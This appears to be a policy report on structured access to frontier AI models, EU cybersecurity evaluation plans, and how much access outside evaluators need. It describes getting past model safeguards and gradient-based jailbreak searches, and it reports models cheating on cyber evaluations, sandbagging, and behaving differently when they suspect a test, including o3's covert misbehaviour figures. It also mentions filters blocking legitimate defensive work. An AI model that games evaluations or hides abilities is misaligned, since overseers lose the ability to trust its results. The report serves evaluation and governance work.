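# Structured access to advanced AI models and the planned European evaluation capacity

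## Access to AI models: the basic terms and the European bodies involved

Structured access means that the developer of an AI model lets chosen people use or test it under set conditions, without handing over the model itself. The conditions can cover who the users are, how they reach the model and what they may do with it. In 2026 companies applied such conditions mainly to models that are good at finding security flaws in software. In July of that year, the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) made the question of who in Europe should get those models a matter of EU policy.

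The Commission defines frontier models as "the most advanced AI models available or under development". They are general-purpose, so the same model can draft letters, write programs and look for security flaws in other people's programs. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, calls the company that develops a model and makes it available its provider. The main frontier providers, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are American. The Commission acknowledges that frontier capabilities are "mainly developed outside of the EU" and criticises the opaque, foreign-led processes that often determine who gets access to them. Euronews noted the dependence in its headline *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026). For a European ministry or power company, access to a frontier model nearly always means access to a foreign company's product.

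### Four routes to a model

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that someone has to load onto specialised chips to run the model. Access to the model depends largely on whose chips those are.

Most people use a model through a chat product, such as a website or app. Businesses more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers, with a secret key that identifies the account. A security team would choose this route to have a model examine thousands of code files or operate testing tools. In both cases, the weights stay on machines that the provider or its cloud partner runs. A third option is hosting in the customer's own environment, where the provider supplies a copy of the model to run in a company's or government's data centre, or in a closed cloud reserved for it. Finally,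 users can have the weights themselves, as anyone can with an open-weight model, whose developer has published them for download.

| Route | What the provider can see | What the provider can limit | Can the provider switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Conversations and account details | Topics, volume and tools; filters can stop an answer | Yes, for one account or for everyone |
| API | Requests and answers, unless the contract or a cloud partner keeps them from it | The same, customer by customer | Yes, by cancelling the key |
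| Hosting with the customer | Little or nothing, unless the customer reports it | Whatever it trained into the model, plus contract terms | Not if the system is closed to it |
| Possession of the weights | Nothing | Licence terms, and trained-in refusals that the holder can remove | No |

A US lawsuit documents the hosting route in some detail. Anthropic sued after the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk in a dispute over two uses the company would not permit: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out undisputed facts about two versions of the company's model, Claude. The commercial version runs with safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using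 that version in 2025, and some of its prompts were refused until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. The version for national security users, Claude Gov, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Anthropic also cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the deployed model or shut it down. Its ban on the two disputed uses is contractual, and it has no technical means of enforcing it.

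American judges have split on whether that is enough to make a supplier trustworthy. The district court found for Anthropic on most of its claims in August 2026. A month later, an appeals court in Washington, ruling on a parallel designation under a different law, sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A provider could do that before delivery, so the absence of an off switch afterwards does not address this fear. The customer can protect itself by testing each model before using it. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers already do so without Anthropic's supervision, and the district court noted that the government's record did not explain why such testing would be inadequate. Anthropic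 asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the appeal was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

A delivered copy of a model also becomes outdated. Anthropic cannot update Claude the way a company updates ordinary software; it has to train a new model, and the customer has to replace the old one. The provider's only leverage over a customer who hosts the model is therefore that it can withhold the next version. It has much more leverage over an API customer because it can cut off access, and its government may be able to do the same. In June 2026, restrictions kept some users off two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, until the 30th, Techzine reported. The Commission was referring to this weakness when it described Europe as a user of systems "that others can suddenly switch off".

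When someone holds the weights outright, they do not have this worry and the provider does not have this control. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples, can remove even the refusals that a developer trained into the model. Structured access in the strict sense therefore covers the chat product and the API, but covers hosting only where contract terms and the customer's own security keep the copy from spreading.

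### Why the same skill serves attack and repair

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. To repair one, a defender has to find it, work out how an attacker would reach it and, usually, build a working exploit to show that the danger is real. An attacker takes the same steps and then uses the exploit. A model therefore cannot learn the defender's work without learning most of the attacker's, which makes cyber ability dual-use.

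An experiment at CERT-EU, the computer emergency response team for the EU's own institutions, illustrates the overlap. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* describes how the team built a chain of AI agents, each assigned to one class of vulnerability and all drawing on a shared store of findings. The agents survey a target, analyse its source code, identify flaws and exploit them. They then write a patch for each confirmed flaw and can submit it for merging into the code. Without the patching stage, the system would be an attack tool. CERT-EU used publicly available models and assumes that hostile states and criminal groups can build something similar.

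Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, for defensive work. In Anthropic's own test on the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the model produced working exploits 181 times in several hundred attempts. The company's previous model had produced two.

Attackers and defenders use the same skill, but defenders have more work to do. An attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to check every reported flaw, including the non-existent ones that models sometimes report, then write a fix, test it and install it without breaking anything. CERT-EU says large organisations commonly take 30 to 60 days to do this. The fix itself can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of the program. CERT-EU cites a Google estimate that attackers now exploit a newly disclosed vulnerability an average of seven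 days *before* a patch exists, compared with 63 days after disclosure in 2018. That figure is a mean, so a few flaws that were exploited long before anyone noticed will weigh heavily in it, but there is little doubt that the time to exploitation is shrinking. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, reports that one unnamed organisation catalogued about 80 vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the same quarter of 2026. After it adopted tools built on frontier models, the count rose to about 500 a day, which is too many for anyone to repair by the old methods. In November ENISA was still warning about the shrinking time to exploitation, as Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) reports.

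Providers can't easily rely on filtering requests, because "Find the flaw in this program and prove that it works" may come from the program's owner or from a thief, and the wording may not show which. The identity of the person asking is often better evidence of intent, which is the practical reason for vetting users. Vetting mainly gives defenders a temporary head start. ENISA wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models might reach a similar level within 9 to 12 months, although CERT-EU thinks closed models will remain better at the most advanced exploit development for longer. If ENISA is right, a European defender who waits a year for access will have lost most of the benefit of the head start.

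### Using a model and evaluating it

A government may want access to a frontier model to use it, for example to find and repair flaws in the software behind its tax system. A regulator or an independent tester instead wants access to evaluate the model, judging whether it could help an attacker do serious harm and whether the provider's safeguards would prevent that.

In a footnote to the Action Plan, the Commission distinguishes testing a model for cyber resilience from evaluating it in support of the AI Act. The testing shows whether the model suits a particular security task, while the evaluation assesses the risks that come from the model and how well the provider has reduced them. The Commission adds that the two require "different skills and resources".

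The ministry and the evaluator also need different things from the model. The ministry wants as few refusals as possible, because each one interrupts legitimate work, and it can stop once it has fixed its own systems. An evaluator has to record refusals, try to get round them as a malicious user would, and look for the worst the model can do. The ministry's work produces a list of faults in its own software, which it will want to keep secret, even from the provider, while the evaluator's produces a judgement about the model that may affect whether other people should have it at all. A licence that permits only defensive use would suit the ministry but might well not cover the evaluator's work.

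Press reports often confuse access for defence with access for evaluation, as in the coverage of ENISA's access to Anthropic's Mythos. Techzine reported it as entry to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected organisations, whose members may use the model only for defence. TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* presented the agency's work as "a European regulator" testing dangerous models, and as a reply to critics who think the AI Act is mainly paperwork. But the Commission, not ENISA, enforces the AI Act against model providers, and membership of a company's defensive programme gives an agency no authority over that company. TNW also noted that neither the Commission nor Anthropic had said which configuration of the model ENISA was testing. A defender can accept that uncertainty if the tool finds flaws, but it would be a serious defect in an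 evaluation, because a result holds only for the version and safeguards actually tested.

### The European bodies

The European Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes laws and, since August 2026, has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on providers of general-purpose models. Its AI Office handles this enforcement. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. TNW puts the team that began enforcement at 36 people, but it may be counting a different group. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service, already runs a platform that the Commission thinks it could adapt for trying out AI security tools.

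ENISA, founded in 2004 and based in Athens, advises governments and businesses, supports product certification and helps national authorities work together. CERT-EU has the narrower job of defending the EU's institutions, bodies and agencies. Most of the public systems that need protecting belong to the member states. Their national authorities, such as the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, issue warnings and help organisations respond to attacks. National supervisors also apply the EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, to 18 sectors, including energy, transport, banking and health.

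AI security institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. The best known is the UK's AI Security Institute, which is outside the EU. Techzine reported that it was among the first organisations outside the United States to stress-test the original Mythos. The European Commission relies on the institute's research to describe how fast AI's cyber abilities are growing. The Commission also acknowledges that most of the leading external evaluators who test models before release are based outside the EU.

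The Action Plan contains three relevant promises. The Commission, with ENISA, is to write a European Blueprint for structured access to advanced AI for cybersecurity by the end of 2026. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are to build a secure platform, also by the end of 2026, where organisations can try AI tools on security tasks. Although its name includes the word "testing", the platform is for using AI tools, not evaluating models. An EU capacity to evaluate the models themselves is to follow in 2027. The European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* web page, last updated on 24 November 2026, still lists the Blueprint as forthcoming.

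## 2019 to 2022: the idea of structured access

The term "structured access" in the title of the planned European Blueprint goes back to 2022, when Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, used it for something the American company OpenAI was already doing. OpenAI had held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and in 2020 it sold access to the next model, GPT-3, without publishing it.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

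In early 2019, research labs normally published their language models. OpenAI made an exception for GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word in a text. GPT-2 could continue an opening line for a page, and on familiar subjects about half of its attempts were reasonable. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with faked posts and automate spam and phishing. It withheld the weights, training code and data, and published a much smaller model instead. OpenAI conceded that some researchers could reproduce the full model, but it hoped to keep their number small at first and give the field time to discuss what to do.

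In May 2019 OpenAI turned this into a plan to publish larger versions in steps, watching for misuse after each one, while sharing the largest with selected partners who studied the risks. MIT Technology Review reported that the first version was 8% of the full size and the second about a quarter. By August OpenAI had found no malicious use of the published versions and knew of five other groups that had rebuilt the whole model, according to DeepLearning.AI's *How to Share Dangerous AI*. It released the full model in November. The absence of known malicious use could mean that the precaution worked or that the model was never very dangerous. The rebuilt models show more clearly that OpenAI could delay the spread of GPT-2's abilities by only some months.

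The digital rights group EFF criticized OpenAI for giving a few journalists the full GPT-2 before publication but not sharing it with the public. EFF said that alarmed headlines followed.

In June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API and did not publish the model's weights. Customers sent text to the company's servers and got text back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would pay for its research, the model was too large and expensive for most people to run themselves, and the company could respond to misuse more easily. It wrote that an API "feels inherently safer" than open release, where access "cannot be adjusted" if harmful uses turn up. The first two reasons would have led a company with no worries about misuse to the same decision.

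Customers needed OpenAI's approval to gain access. Before an application could go live, OpenAI's staff asked how risky and how open-ended it was, who the end users would be and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. They worried most about products that let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject. A product with a narrow topic, short outputs and a human checking the results had a better chance of approval.

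### Shevlane's definition

In *Structured access*, Shevlane (2022) generalised from this practice and proposed that developers offer "controlled, arm's length interactions with their AI systems". This was meant to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available while still letting people use the safe ones.

Shevlane contrasted structured access with the two choices that labs then thought they had. A lab that publishes its model lets everyone study and use it, but usually cannot know what they do with it or stop them. If the lab keeps the model in-house, the public loses the useful applications, and outside researchers cannot learn enough about the model to judge whether it is safe. This second choice was common in 2022. Shevlane wrote in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary of the paper, that labs had kept many of the previous year's most capable models entirely to themselves.

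Earlier debates about publication had treated a model as information, like a scientific result, so the only decision was who should receive it and when. Shevlane classed the handling of GPT-2 as selective disclosure of this kind. The partners received the model before others, but a partner who has a copy can do anything with it that the technology permits. However, a model is also a tool, and people can use it without having a copy, as GPT-3's customers could when they wrote product descriptions.

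For structured access to work, the developer needs two kinds of control. Controls on use determine who may use the model, for what purposes and how much. Controls on modification and copying stop users from getting around those limits, for example by retraining the model until it no longer refuses requests, or by working out from the product how to build an unrestricted copy.

With cloud delivery, the model runs on the developer's servers, so the weights never leave and the developer can inspect, limit or refuse any request. Restrictions built into software on the user's own machine are weaker, because the user controls the machine and has unlimited time to get around them. Customers can even fine-tune a cloud model, as OpenAI came to allow with GPT-3, because the altered version stays on the same servers. A customer can still collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model to imitate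 them, a method called distillation. Theft also becomes easier as the developer reveals more of the model's inner workings.

Shevlane bases the case for structured access on reversibility. The Collingridge dilemma, a standard problem in technology policy, is that people discover a technology's effects only once it is too widespread to change. A developer who has kept the model can still restrict or withdraw it when harm is discovered.

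### The controls one by one

In an identity check, the provider asks who the customer is and what they want the model for. This keeps out anonymous users and makes the others traceable. However, the provider can't tell from the check what an approved customer will do later, or who else is using their secret key. Honest applicants may also fail if they have no well-known employer to vouch for them.

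*Terms of use* work mainly on businesses with a reputation or a contract to lose. OpenAI's terms for GPT-3, for example, ruled out targeted political advertising. Criminals will agree to any terms, so against them the terms only give the provider clear grounds for closing the account.

A *rate limit* caps how many requests an account can make or how long the answers can be. It suited the worries of 2019 well, because spam and faked posts do most of their damage through volume. It also slows distillation. It does very little to stop someone who needs only one working exploit, and people with many accounts can split a large job between accounts unless identity checks catch them.

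*Filters* automatically check requests and answers and block some of them. They act before any harm is done, but an attacker can split a forbidden task into pieces that each look harmless. Filters can also block legitimate defensive work. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, investigated a break-in in 2026, the guardrails on American frontier models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

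*Logging* lets the provider look back over thousands of requests and find patterns that no single request would show, including kinds of misuse that nobody had thought to filter for. This turned out to matter, because OpenAI reported after two years of running its API that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. Logging does not stop anything by itself, and it fails where the provider cannot read the traffic, as with Claude Gov.

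*Revocation* means closing a user's account or withdrawing the model from everyone. It cannot take back an exploit the user has already saved. Law-abiding customers can also lose access to a model, as some did in June 2026.

The controls depend on one another. A provider needs identity checks to stop users whose access it has revoked from opening new accounts, and it needs logs to check that users follow its terms rather than trusting them to do so.

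### Objections and replies

Critics of structured access object first to the power it gives the provider. A company that controls every use of an important technology can favour its partners, shut out rivals and change its mind. Critics soon had an example in GPT-3. By September 2020 OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for the API, and that month it agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). Open models avoid this problem, and Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) bases its case for them mainly on ownership. It cites a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code without needing anyone's permission.

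Shevlane replied that the company could delegate decisions about permitted uses to a neutral third party, and that governments could eventually forbid some uses and require that outsiders be able to study widely used models. This answers the objection in principle, but in 2022 nobody had built the institutions he described, and OpenAI was still making the decisions for GPT-3 alone.

A second worry is that structured access may limit outside research. Shevlane pointed out that researchers had learned a good deal about GPT-3 through the API by testing its answers for truthfulness and bias. Developers could go further by giving researchers special logins, sharing versions saved at earlier stages of training, or running researchers' code on the model and sending back only the results. But researchers who work through an API still need the provider's permission. OpenAI's academic programme had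 tens of thousands of applicants in 2020, admitted very few, and gave priority to work on fairness and representation, so the company under study was also choosing the research topics. Some safety research, including part of the work of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), needs the weights themselves. From 2023, researchers began to study how much access evaluators need.

Models offered through an API can also be misused, as OpenAI's experience showed. The case for structured access is that the provider can see at least some of this misuse and respond to it, whereas the publisher of an open model can do neither. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared safeguards on the two kinds of model. In simulated attacks, simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, between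 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The study comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude, and shows only that these particular attacks failed. Still, the difference is in the expected direction, since anyone who holds the weights can remove safeguards that an API customer can only try to bypass.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face and a supporter of open release, responds that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated, because hospitals cannot change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes both. Each is right about some defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work during an emergency, while most hospitals do not.

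### How far open models trail

The remaining objection is that restricting a model achieves little if someone else soon publishes an equally capable one. Within months, five groups had published models as capable as GPT-2. Whether the objection holds for the cyber models of 2026 depends on how long others take to publish equivalents, which several organisations have measured.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short security tasks, the best open model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models in simulated company networks, including one that requires a chain of 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that network as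 a closed model almost seven months older. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

Other estimates range from three months to ten. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, compared scores on a general index. He found that on 3 December the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best public closed one, and the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had estimated in the spring that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, was about eight months behind, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open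 models?*, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Under structured access, a vetted defender may be using one of those unreleased models, which would make the defender's lead longer than the gap between publicly available models.

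The best test so far began in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders. In September Fasano and colleagues wrote that similarly capable models "have now arrived", meaning GLM-5.3, which may have been a little early. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so it matched the closed frontier of January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. The evidence was much stronger by November, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In three new simulated networks, that model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June (AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). The head start that began in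 April had therefore lasted about seven months, and ENISA's July estimate of a further 9 to 12 months was too long.

Seven months is still useful if defenders use the time. The organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. In a study listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, researchers found that GLM-5.3 can turn Firefox fixes that are public but have not yet reached users into working exploits for about $1,000 each.

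Even Z.ai adopted part of the idea. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of further safety work while giving selected security partners access in controlled environments. OpenAI had taken a similar approach with GPT-2, but in stages that lasted months rather than days. Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control of the model once it released the weights. Because structured access restricts one developer's model, it can keep an ability scarce only while every other developer with the same ability restricts it too.

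### Who sets the conditions

Shevlane described in some detail what a developer could control, but said much less about who should decide how to use those controls. The candidates were the developer, a neutral third party and the state. The developer knows the model best but profits from its sale. A third party would have no such interest, but would depend on the developer for information and for enforcement, since only the developer can close an account. A government could compel the developer, but only if the developer is under its jurisdiction. *Sharing Powerful AI Models* refers to "government regulation" without specifying which government, although a model that runs on servers in one country can have users in nearly every other.

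This mattered little when the product was GPT-3 and those refused access were mostly start-ups and academics. It became a dispute between governments in the spring of 2026, when companies were choosing which of the world's banks, software makers and public agencies could use their best tools for finding security flaws.

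## 2023 to early 2026: how much access an evaluator needs

The controls that OpenAI put on GPT-3 also restricted the people who wanted to check it. An outside tester usually had the same API access as a paying customer and knew little about how the company had trained the model. Shevlane had suggested special logins for researchers. From 2023, other researchers worked out how much of a model these logins should reveal for an outsider to judge whether it is dangerous, and how a developer can reveal that much and still keep control of the model.

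### What outside researchers lacked

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, kept Shevlane's definition of structured access but added a second purpose, supporting safety research by outsiders. They asked what "minimally sufficient access" would be, meaning the least a researcher needs for a given piece of safety work. A developer that wants outsiders to check a model may have to reveal a good deal about its inner workings, which it would have no reason to do if it only wanted to prevent misuse.

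One study sorted access into five kinds: sampling (sending prompts and reading the answers), fine-tuning, inspecting the model's internals, modifying them, and background information such as the training data. It then drew on 66 safety papers and interviews with 12 researchers. In 32 of the papers, the researchers studied models that they or their employers had built, and they relied on an API alone in only six. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access largely decided which projects they took on. Missing information also led to errors. One author attributed a model's behaviour to a particular training method, and learned after publication that the developer had not used it.

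Evaluation seemed to be the exception, because researchers who tested what models could do mostly needed only prompts and answers. However, this evidence comes from published papers, and researchers who needed more access than they had may never have published. The interviewees also expected simple testing to become inadequate as models improved.

Bucknall and Trager therefore proposed a research API. It would let researchers identify exactly which model they were using, still access old versions, fine-tune models, and see the probabilities behind each answer. More trusted researchers would get more sensitive access, and a board independent of the company's own research could decide who qualified.

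### Black, grey and white boxes

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, went further and argued that evaluators could not do a rigorous job with prompts and answers alone. They distinguished several kinds of access:

- **Black-box access** lets the evaluator choose inputs and study outputs.
- **Grey-box access** adds some internal information. This might be the probability that the model gave to each possible next word, or some of its activations, the numbers that pass through the model while it works on an answer.
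- **White-box access** covers the full internals: the weights, all activations, the gradients (which show how a small change in any of these numbers would alter the result), and the freedom to fine-tune.
- **Outside-the-box access** covers material about the model, such as code, training data and the company's own test results.

They also described "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. This is the version that fits structured access.

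Their central argument is that a black-box tester can prove a fault exists by finding a prompt that triggers it, but cannot prove there is no fault with any finite number of prompts. The tester also cannot examine the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault.

With white-box access, an evaluator can use gradients to search for inputs that defeat the safeguards, which is much more efficient than guessing. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, came from such searches on open models. Fine-tuning also lets the evaluator search for abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed.

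Companies had argued the opposite. While lobbying the EU on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system than access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs (quoted by Casper and colleagues). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes an independent case for black-box testing as the minimum that every auditor should have. Auditors can easily query an AI system many times, the method works whatever the system's design, and the results show how the system behaves in practice.

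That argument is good when the evaluator is testing a product on sale with its safeguards in place, but it is weaker for a new model with dangerous abilities, because the evaluator also needs to know what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards or stole the weights.

Practice changed slowly. In January 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still described grey-box and white-box access as "highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. Its examples of deeper access are tests by AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, and pilots with the non-profit evaluators METR and Apollo Research.

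### Model, information and time

By then Europe had a Code of Practice that asks providers to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the word. The Commission has a separate legal right to inspect models itself. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to define appropriate access by dividing it into three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

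Too little model access, information or time can cause a false negative, in which the evaluator misses a dangerous ability that the model has. More *model access* lets the evaluator try more ways of drawing the ability out (elicitation). *Information* helps the evaluator interpret the results. For example, an evaluator who can read the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model, can tell whether the model was unable to answer a question or was instructed not to. *Time* lets the evaluator build new tests and repeat ones that broke. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

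A false positive is the opposite error, in which the evaluator overestimates the model. Charnock and colleagues say less about this error, but they recommend more time and context so that the evaluator can repeat a surprising result before reporting it. In cyber tests, false positives also arise because models cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An evaluator who sees only that the model reached its target may count a shortcut as a successful attack, so it is important to read the full record of what the model did.

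The dimensions of access can partly make up for one another. A model's output probabilities reveal more per attempt than its answers alone, so they help an evaluator who is short of time. But a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, is very hard to find without access to the model's internals, even for someone who has all the training data. Extra documents are also of little use to an evaluator who has no time to read them.

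Charnock and colleagues combined the three dimensions into Access Levels 1 to 3, each of which includes everything in the level below.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and answers; versions saved during training; a "helpful-only" version without the training to refuse; the chain of thought (the model's written reasoning); filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks words; output probabilities; the filters' verdicts | All activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards a goal that the evaluator defines; full access to the filters |
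| Training data | Excluded sources; dual-use topics included; subjects of fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing | Detailed contents; how the company selected and filtered the data |
| Deployment | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Connections to tools and data; run-time settings | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
| Company's own tests | Statements about the results, including conflicting ones | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
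| Safeguards | List, design and performance figures | Nothing | Filter thresholds; safety training examples; rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

The lowest level, AL1, gives an evaluator more than its name, "black-box model access and minimal information", suggests. It lets the evaluator switch off the filters and use a version of the model that was never trained to refuse, and tests of dangerous abilities depend heavily on these two permissions. Paying customers have neither, so an evaluator who has only the public API is well below AL1.

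Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the Code's standard of "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. This is their reading of a text they admit is open to interpretation. They count AL2 as the state of the art because companies have already offered several of its parts, such as fine-tuning and output probabilities. They also consider it "clearly within reach" because they expect no great security risk and think existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with what risk remains. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

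They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with significantly greater abilities, and AL3 for the largest jumps or when the release decision depends on the result. This is somewhat circular because nobody knows how large the jump is until someone has tested the model. In practice, how much access outside evaluators got would depend on the provider's own early tests.

### One test at three levels

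Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model can break into a company's network. In the test, the model starts with an ordinary employee's account on a set of simulated machines. It has to find a flaw, steal an administrator's password, move from machine to machine and copy a file from a protected database.

The evaluator first tries the public product, and it refuses. This shows only that the safeguards stopped this request in this wording.

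**At AL1**, the evaluator turns off the filters and switches to the helpful-only version. If that version reaches the database without cheating, the model has the ability and only the safeguards were stopping it. The evaluator can then test how robust those safeguards are. If the helpful-only version also refuses, the evaluator looks for the reason in the chain of thought and the system prompt. The run does not count as a failure, because refusing a task does not show that the model is unable to do it.

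The model may instead attempt the task but get stuck at the administrator's password. The evaluator can then check the chain of thought for signs that it misread the network, ran out of steps or suspected a test. The evaluator can also give it better tools and a larger budget. AISI and the security company Irregular found that larger budgets raised models' success rates on cyber tasks, so a low cap can produce false negatives. If the model still fails, the evaluator can conclude only that it did not get past the password with these prompts, tools and budget. The evaluator can compare this result with the developer's statement about its own tests. If the developer's staff got the model further, the outside test was too weak, but even if the results match, both may have missed the same thing.

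**At AL2**, the evaluator can fine-tune the model on worked solutions from other networks and run the test again. If the model now succeeds, anyone able to fine-tune a copy could easily have obtained the ability. However, the examples may have taught the model the skill instead of uncovering it. To check, the evaluator can give the same training to an older model. If that model improves just as much, the result reflects the examples more than the new model. Failure after fine-tuning is stronger evidence of inability than failure at AL1, because unwillingness or an unfamiliar type of task is less likely to explain it.

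If the model chooses a working command at the password step one time in twenty, ten attempts will all miss it about 60% of the time. The probabilities show the evaluator that the command was among the likely choices, so the evaluator can keep going. When the public version refuses a request, the filters' verdicts show whether a filter stopped it or the model itself declined.

**At AL3**, the evaluator can investigate whether the model is deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). The evaluator looks in the activations for signs that the model recognises a test, suppresses those signals and runs the test again. If the model then reaches the database, the earlier failures were false negatives. If it still fails, shows no internal sign of holding back, and also fails in the company's full transcripts, the evaluator has about the best evidence of inability currently available. This is not proof,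 because methods for reading activations are imperfect and the same model may get past the password when better tools are available. If the public version refuses, the evaluator can use the filter thresholds to see how close the request came to getting through.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI on the o3 model. When the researchers removed the passages of reasoning in which o3 suspected an evaluation, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Evaluators with ordinary black-box access cannot edit a model's reasoning in this way. Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. An evaluator who reads only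 the chain of thought could therefore miss most of this awareness.

These figures come from tests of deception and similar behaviour, so they do not show that models hide their hacking skills. Apollo Research also has an interest in the matter because it carries out such evaluations. Still, an evaluator at AL1 who watches a model fail has no good way to rule out sandbagging.

The level of access matters less when the model succeeds. A genuine break-in at AL1 shows that the model has the ability, and deeper access would add only detail. AL1 may therefore be enough for a regulator who suspects that a model is dangerous and wants to show it, but a regulator who has to accept a provider's assurance that the model is not dangerous has reason to ask for AL2 or AL3.

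### What deeper access puts at risk

An evaluator's permissions would also be useful to a criminal or a competitor. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use the helpful-only version in a real cyberattack. Output probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct parts of the model.

The most detailed account of these risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. It draws on three workshops and on consultations with individual experts, 39 people in all, including staff of AI companies and evaluators. Google supported the project. The report contains a matrix that rates how much each kind of access would help with each kind of harm. "High" means that the attack would be much harder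 without that access, "medium" that the access helps meaningfully, and "low" that its contribution is indirect or limited. A dash means no rating.

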